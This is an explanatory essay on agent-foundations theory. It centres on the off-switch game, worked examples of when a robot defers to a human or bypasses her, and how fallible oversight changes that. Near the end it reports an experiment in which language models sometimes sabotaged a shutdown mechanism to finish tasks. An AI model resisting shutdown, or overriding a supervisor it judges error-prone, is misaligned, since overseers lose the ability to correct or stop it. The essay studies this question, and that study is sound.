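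*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that to keep getting good results when something interferes with the world, an agent must know what affects those results, what affects those things in turn, and so on.

Richens and Everitt show that if an agent adapts perfectly to changes in its environment, an observer can almost always recover the full network of causes behind the results the agent cares about. If the agent does slightly worse than the best possible, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large range of changes, affecting every relevant variable, although the agent may be told what has changed. It covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as making a diagnosis, though Richens and Everitt expect to be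 able to remove that restriction. Their test used 1,000 simulated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

### Predicting an agent somewhere new

An observer who has watched an agent in only one environment is in a much worse position. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much of the agent's behaviour elsewhere that observer can predict. They make the task easier by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own world model, that the observer can see how well it does, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment it knows.

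Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of the patients it has seen had good blood pressure. It now has to treat patients on a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the AI's past experience equally well:

| Patients | Recover with treatment A | Recover with treatment B |
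|---|---|---|
| Those the AI has already seen | 40% | 60% |
| Those on the second drug, by one model | 20% | 80% |
| Those on the second drug, by the other model | 80% | 40% |

The models differ on the 60% of patients whose blood pressure was not good before, and the record doesn't show what would happen to them with good blood pressure. The AI might therefore choose either treatment. The observer can say only that the AI doesn't consider B more than 40 percentage points worse than A, or more than 80 points better.

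More relevant experience can make the prediction certain. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and that, of these 90, 80 would recover with B and 20 with A. Even if the AI believed that the drug would make all 10 remaining patients recover with A and none with B, it would expect 80 recoveries with B and 30 with A, so the observer could be sure that it would choose B. Watching the agent in several environments also helps. But if the observer knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, they cannot use past behaviour to rule out any choice.

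Bellot and colleagues also prove that an AI's behaviour can't reveal whether it sees its own decisions as fair, if fairness means that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Its view depends on what it believes would have happened in that case, and different beliefs can produce the same behaviour.

Idealisation makes these negative results stronger. If an observer can't predict what a perfect maximiser with accurate beliefs will do, they can't predict a less ideal agent either, because dropping those assumptions only adds possibilities. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's beliefs to be slightly wrong, the limits of 40 and 80 points widened to 55 and 88. No prediction is possible if the AI is pursuing a different goal from the one the observer measures, as the CoinRun agent was, and the observer doesn't know how the two goals are related.

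Altair could cite these theorems as a reason not to expect too much from experiments on current models. Experimenters can also use them to identify which extra observations would narrow the range.

### Language models and the ideal predictor

The commenter who compared agent foundations to string theory asked for a testable prediction. The clearest one available concerns Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, which favours short programs. Some theorists think language models approximate it during in-context learning, when they pick up a pattern from a prompt without further training.

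Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on embedded versions of AIXI, predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences produced by random programs, despite being trained on text. *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (Wyeth, 2025) reports a one-week test in which this prediction apparently held. Larger models seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences. Wyeth called the analysis a little rushed and said it was still unclear whether the models were approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happened to work.

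The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for the theory. But many other theories would have predicted the same result. Short programs have most of the weight, so simple patterns such as repetition are common in the data, and almost any good pattern-finder would do well. A harder test would use the output of a simple random-number generator, which looks patternless but comes from a short program. Solomonoff induction would eventually predict it almost perfectly, whereas a system that only noticed repetition would do no better than chance.

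In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem trained a model on the output of random computations before training it on real data, which reportedly improved its later predictions of text. The idea builds on *Learning Universal Predictors*, in which Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues used universal Turing machines to generate training data for neural networks. Bloem's result suggests that a preference for patterns that short programs can generate is a useful starting point for learning language. It is weaker evidence that ordinary language models acquire this preference, because training on random programs might simply teach a network general skills such as copying and counting. Comparing it with training on other kinds of artificial data would help to separate these explanations.

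In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. They use the theory to derive a method for choosing the examples in a prompt. The method picks the examples the model is least confident about, and they report that it works. However, machine-learning researchers have long chosen training examples in a similar way without reference to Solomonoff, so the method's success doesn't favour this theory over other explanations.

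A simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no language model can match Solomonoff induction on every sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that always outputs the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor will be wrong at every step, but Solomonoff induction would eventually learn the sequence because a program produced it. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* uses a more general version of the argument to show that Solomonoff's approach also fails to meet two plausible requirements for a universal predictor, and critically examines its value as an ideal for machine learning. To make the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction precise, theorists would have to specify which sequences it covers and how large the errors may be.

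All this evidence concerns prediction, and a system could predict sequences superbly without choosing any actions.

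## How to tell when a simplification has broken

Nearly every theorem discussed so far has an assumption that is false of real agents, so a critic who points one out has not yet shown that anything is wrong with the conclusion. Economists have argued about this for decades. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, ask critics to show how a particular result depends on a particular false assumption. There are at least five ways to look for such a dependence:

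- find the step of the proof that uses the assumption
- relax the assumption by degrees
- calculate where the conclusion reverses
- try to derive the conclusion from models that are false in other ways
- ask what observation would count against it

A small game about a robot with an off switch is enough to try out all five, and to see what each can miss.

### Why the robot leaves its switch alone

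In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering a single action. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to permit it or press the switch. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but only she knows whether the action would be good for her.

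Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −1. Acting at once is then worth 1 on average. If the robot defers, the human permits the action when it is worth 3 and stops it when it is worth −1, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The robot therefore does best to leave its switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever a robot believes about an action it is considering, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out well or badly. This seemed to answer Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a robot a reason to avoid being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that machines with an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives would be safer.

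### What the proof needs

The proof is short enough to search line by line. *U* is the value of the action to the person.

```
value of deferring = average of [ U × P(she permits it, given U) ]
                   = average of max(U, 0)    if she always judges correctly
                   ≥ max(average of U, 0)
```

The last line is the better of acting and switching off. Her good judgement comes in only at the second line. Three other assumptions are already in the first:

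| Assumption | How the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The robot wants only what is good for her | The same *U* scores outcomes for both of them |
| Asking is free | The action is worth *U* whether or not the robot asks first |
| She knows what the action is worth | Her answer can depend on *U* |

The search also shows which assumptions the proof doesn't need. The robot's beliefs need not be accurate, because the inequality holds for any beliefs. A robot that is wrongly 99% sure the action is good will still defer to a perfect judge. How she reaches her decisions doesn't matter either. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski point out that a model can be right about people's behaviour even if it is wrong about their thoughts, and here she could decide entirely by gut feeling as long as her answers were correct.

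Lehtinen and Kuorikoski give the economist William Niskanen's 1970s model of bureaucracy as an example of a result that does depend on its psychological assumptions. Niskanen assumed that bureaucrats maximise their budgets and concluded that a public bureau produces more than its sponsor wants. The conclusion doesn't follow without the assumption, which is doubtful because a manager may win promotion to another bureau by cutting the present one's budget. The off-switch result depends just as heavily on the robot wanting what is good for the person, and nobody has shown that training reliably produces such a goal.

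Searching a proof for the assumptions it uses can miss those that are part of the setting, such as that the robot decides only once and that the person is its only source of information. It can also flag an assumption that another proof of the same conclusion could do without.

### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

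```
value of deferring = 0.5 × (1 − e) × 3  +  0.5 × e × (−1)
                   = 1.5 − 2e
```

Acting is still worth 1, so deferring is better only while *e* is below 0.25. The original conclusion therefore still holds if she makes occasional mistakes. Deferring is worth 1.4 if she is wrong 5% of the time, but only 0.9 if she is wrong 30% of the time, and then a robot that cares only about her welfare will bypass her.

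Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already relaxed this assumption. Their example was a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. They also derived a condition for deferring when the robot's belief about an action's value is normally distributed. The variance of that belief, multiplied by how sharply the human's approval responds to the action's value, must exceed the size of the robot's average estimate, multiplied by the chance that the human overrules it.

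The figure of 25% belongs to these payoffs and this degree of uncertainty. It shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Deferring is better while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 75% | 2 | 10% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 2.96 | 0.3% |

A robot that is certain the action is good will not defer to a person who ever makes mistakes. The accuracy of the robot's beliefs made no difference when the person was a perfect judge, but it matters a great deal when the person can be wrong. Suppose the action has a 50% chance of being good, the robot believes the chance is 99%, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. The robot acts, which is worth 1 to the person on average, when deferring would have been worth 1.3.

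A designer could try to prevent this by making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the robot will then do worse. If the evidence supports 90% confidence and she is wrong 10% of the time, a robot built to be only 50% confident will defer and earn 2.42 on average instead of 2.6.

The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters, and with these payoffs she is more likely to be ignored for being overcautious than for being careless. If *a* is the chance that she stops a good action and *b* the chance that she permits a bad one, the robot with even odds defers while 3*a* + *b* is below 1. If she approves everything (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), the robot is indifferent between asking and acting. If she never permits a bad action but stops 40% of the good ones (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 0), deferring is worth only 0.9, compared with 1 for acting, so the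 robot has a reason to bypass her.

### Removing one assumption at a time

Replacing the perfect judge with a fallible one is a simple case of de-idealisation. McMullin thought scientists could justify a simplified model by gradually correcting its false assumptions in this way. Luo and Chua recount his example of Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored the effects of relativity on the electron. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added them. Sommerfeld's model predicted finer details of hydrogen's spectrum and gave the same results as Bohr's when the electron moved slowly compared with light. Physicists could therefore see that Bohr's main results did not depend on leaving relativity out. Likewise, setting *e* to zero in the formula above gives the original 1.5.

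Some of decision theory's assumptions come off as cleanly. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, starts with an agent that knows exactly what each option would lead to and picks the best. If the agent has only probabilities, it should pick the option with the highest expected utility, and the original rule is the special case in which one outcome is certain. Weirich then limits how many considerations the agent can process without effort. Such an agent can ignore everything that would happen whatever it chose, and under his assumptions it will still rank its options in the same order. (He continues to assume that the agent can pick out the relevant considerations for free, which for a real agent may be most of the work.)

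The danger of working through a list like this is that several small departures can add up. Let asking cost *c*, and let the robot gain *k* for itself whenever the action goes ahead, whatever the action does for the person. With even odds she permits half of all actions however often she errs, so deferring brings the robot only half of *k*. It defers if:

```
2e + c + k/2 < 0.5
```

The 0.5 on the right is the value of a perfect veto, and all three departures use it up.

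| Chance of a mistake | Cost of asking | Robot's own gain | Left side | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Defers |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Defers |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Defers |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | Acts |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Acts |

A theorist who tested the assumptions separately would find that the result holds under each departure in the top three rows. The result fails in the fourth row, which combines two of these departures. It also fails in the last row, which combines departures that are all smaller than those above them.

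Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, have a more basic objection to the idea that scientists can simply reverse their idealisations. Scientists usually begin with something simple rather than stripping down a full description of the world, so they have no original to go back to. The factors they left out may also affect each other, in which case adding one back changes the parts already in the model. Knuuttila and Morgan call this work of adding factors back "recomposing", one of their four kinds of de-idealisation. The others are reformulating a model's mathematics, making its abstract concepts concrete, and fitting it to a particular situation.

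Adding a second round to the off-switch game shows how a simplification can break. Suppose the robot will face the same action twice, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. In the first round the robot defers, because her error rate is below the limit of 25%. She approves. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability that the action is good rises from 50% to 90%. The limit for a robot that confident is 3.6%, so in the second round it acts without asking. If her approval was a mistake, she doesn't get a chance to correct it. The second round does more than add a term to the formula, because her first answer now also affects whether the robot will defer to her again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions for later work.

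### When several models agree

Robustness analysis checks whether a conclusion holds across several models that make different false assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if it does, the conclusion depends relatively little on the details of any one model. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski apply this reasoning to rational-choice models and conclude that a false assumption about psychology does not matter if the result is demonstrably robust to it.

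Researchers have modelled human error in the off-switch game in at least three ways since 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues modelled a person who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for her, and they let the robot hold any beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues (2025) called that kind of person unrealistic and instead modelled one who compares the options with some random error.

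The table applies these to the worked example and shows how often she can be wrong before the robot stops deferring. For Wängberg and colleagues' model, it uses the simplest case, in which both kinds of mistake are equally likely.

| How she makes mistakes | Stops a good action | Permits a bad action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes wants the opposite | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Fewer mistakes at higher stakes (a logistic curve) | 20% | 39% | 30% |
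| Normally distributed noise | 20% | 39% | 30% |

The limits are close, so by Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's standard it hardly matters which account of her mistakes is true. But she has only two choices, so every account reduces to the two numbers *a* and *b*. All three rows are solutions of 3*a* + *b* = 1, so their agreement is not surprising.

Benavoli and colleagues proved general versions of these results. A robot that is uncertain what a rational person wants always does best to defer. If the person makes mistakes, a robot that is certain what she wants never defers, and an uncertain one may still not defer, as in the example when *e* is 0.3. If asking has any drawback, a robot that is certain what the person wants won't defer even if she is rational.

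Benavoli and colleagues then derived similar conclusions for a person who makes no random errors, but who can't tell two options apart when their values are close and then declines to choose. If she only notices differences of more than 2, she can tell +3 from 0 but not −1 from 0. They score her indecision as a pair of possible results with a small penalty, so deferring is worth either just under 1 or just under 1.5. Their propositions cover robots that use either figure, but in this case a robot that uses the lower one will act without her, while one that uses the higher one will defer.

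Benavoli and colleagues explain that their two models lead to such similar conclusions because both describe the same human limitation, a difficulty in telling similar options apart. But if a person finds two options incomparable, the robot will count her changing choices as errors even though she has made no mistake. They warn that a robot can reach different conclusions if it misreads the source of her inconsistency.

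Simulations also tested the robot's own limits by having it estimate a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices in 1,000 cases. When it kept only its single best estimate, it never deferred. Three other methods kept some measure of uncertainty, with different degrees of approximation, and led to fairly similar decisions. The result seems to hold even when the robot calculates roughly, as long as it tracks its uncertainty.

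### A person who cannot see everything

One objection to robustness analysis is that agreement among models proves little if they share a false assumption. In every model so far, the person knows what the action would be worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned that people and robots may have different information, but left this out of the game.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the human and the AI have different information. In its main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files from her computer. The assistant has code for the job, written for either an old or a new operating system. It knows which system the code is for, but not which one her computer runs. She knows which system she has, but can't see the code. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely,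 and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Her system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to give the same answer for both kinds of code. She should refuse on the old system, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and give permission on the new one. This policy has an average payoff of 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best possible arrangement, so an assistant whose only goal is the good of a perfectly rational person should act without asking her half the time.

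The old-style code is the action from the worked example, worth +3 or −1 with equal chance. If the assistant asked about everything, she would refuse this code when it was worth +3 and permit it when it was worth −1. She would be wrong every time, so *e* would be 1 and asking about the code would earn 1.5 − 2 × 1 = −0.5. Her reasoning is faultless, but she lacks the information to judge correctly. The formula still gives the right answer, as long as we don't assume that a rational person has a low *e*.

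Garber and colleagues also show that the original conclusion holds when the person sees everything the assistant sees. The assistant can then always defer to her without loss, even if neither of them sees the whole situation. In the file example, if the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly and they would earn an average of 2. Short of that, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less, and so does letting them exchange limited messages. A designer therefore can't assume that giving the supervisor some of the missing information will make the system easier to supervise.

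This counterexample keeps several earlier simplifications: asking carries no penalty, the person never errs, the game lasts one round, and both players want the same thing. Garber and colleagues report that other researchers have relaxed some of these, including identical goals and penalty-free feedback, but suggest combining those changes with hidden information as future work. As the table of combined departures showed, nobody can infer the joint effect from separate studies.

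### Do models have true and false parts?

*Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) argues that this kind of testing rests on a mistake about what models are. Such testing assumes that we can separate the features of the world that matter from those that don't, and a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, and that in a good model the accurate parts match the features that matter. Rice argues that many of the best scientific models meet none of these conditions. Their assumptions interact to distort nearly everything, including the important causes. He would justify such models by the mathematical techniques they make available and by showing that they belong to a wide class of systems that behave alike for different reasons.

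The off-switch game gives Rice some support. "She always judges correctly" looks like one assumption, but it combines her competence with her access to information, and the formula for *e* can't tell them apart. On the other hand, Garber and colleagues did separate them by building a larger model. In a game this small, theorists can also vary several assumptions together and read off how they interact, as with 2*e* + *c* + *k*/2. Rice's argument is more worrying for AIXI, because the assumption of unlimited computing power affects everything the agent does. Hutter's AIXItl has limits on program length and computing time that a theorist can raise or lower, but each change may alter much of the agent's behaviour at once. (The perfect e-mail system is a problem of another kind, because there the smallest departure from the ideal already changes the answer.)

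Luo and Chua accept that scientists often can't correct assumptions one by one, and that nobody ever has a complete description of the world to compare a model with. They reply that a model needs only to be close, in the respects that matter, to something we have reason to think is more realistic than the model. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how people walk, but not for studying their expressions.

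They describe several ways to establish this closeness. The strictest is to vary a parameter. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, while the van der Waals equation includes a parameter for each. The two laws agree as both parameters go to zero, so physicists can infer that the ideal gas law is accurate at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is still false, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it is accurate enough to check the ideal gas law.

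A looser way is to find the same feature in a different kind of model. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, points where gravity becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry was responsible, but they couldn't test this by relaxing it gradually because the equations were too hard. Starting in the 1960s, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, without assuming symmetry. They had to define a singularity differently, as a path through spacetime that comes to an end, but Luo and Chua consider the two definitions close enough for the new theorems to support the old models.

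Both procedures apply to the off-switch game. Varying *e* is like varying the size of the molecules. Garber and colleagues' theorem about a person who sees everything the assistant sees is more like the singularity theorems, because it shows that deference still holds in a wider class of situations and identifies the condition that deference depends on.

Luo and Chua's standard is easier to meet, but it requires an independent reason to call the second model more realistic. Experiments supplied that reason for gases. In the off-switch game, we have good reason to think that fallible people with limited information are more realistic than perfect judges. We have much less reason to think that a robot that wants only what is good for someone, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, is close to a trained neural network.

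### What would count against it

An observation can show that the off-switch game is a poor model of a particular AI system, but only if somebody has said beforehand what the game predicts for that system.

An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues shows how easily a simplified model of an agent can fail. As Benavoli and colleagues describe it, the experimenters gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than in the user's message.

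This resistance looks like evidence against the off-switch result, but a defender could reply that the models were certain the user wanted the tasks finished, judged the instruction to be a mistake, or had some other aim. The game predicts resistance in each case. If the defender can choose among these explanations after seeing the results, the game is compatible with anything the models do.

A better test would fix the values and the error rate in advance. An experimenter could offer an AI assistant an action that is equally likely to be worth +3 or −1, and tell it that the person who approves its actions is wrong 10% of the time in some trials and 40% in others. An assistant that behaved like the robot in the game would ask for approval at 10% and act by itself at 40%. If it acted by itself in both cases, either it does not share the user's goal or it does not reason as the game describes,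 and the experimenter could vary the payoffs to find out which. One made-up decision would still be weak evidence about a long task with real tools, since small changes in wording can alter what models choose.

If the assistant asked in both cases, the game would also have failed to describe its behaviour, though a developer might welcome that behaviour. An assistant that keeps asking a supervisor who is wrong 40% of the time earns 0.7 on average instead of 1, but it doesn't have to judge whether she is competent enough to decide when to turn it off.
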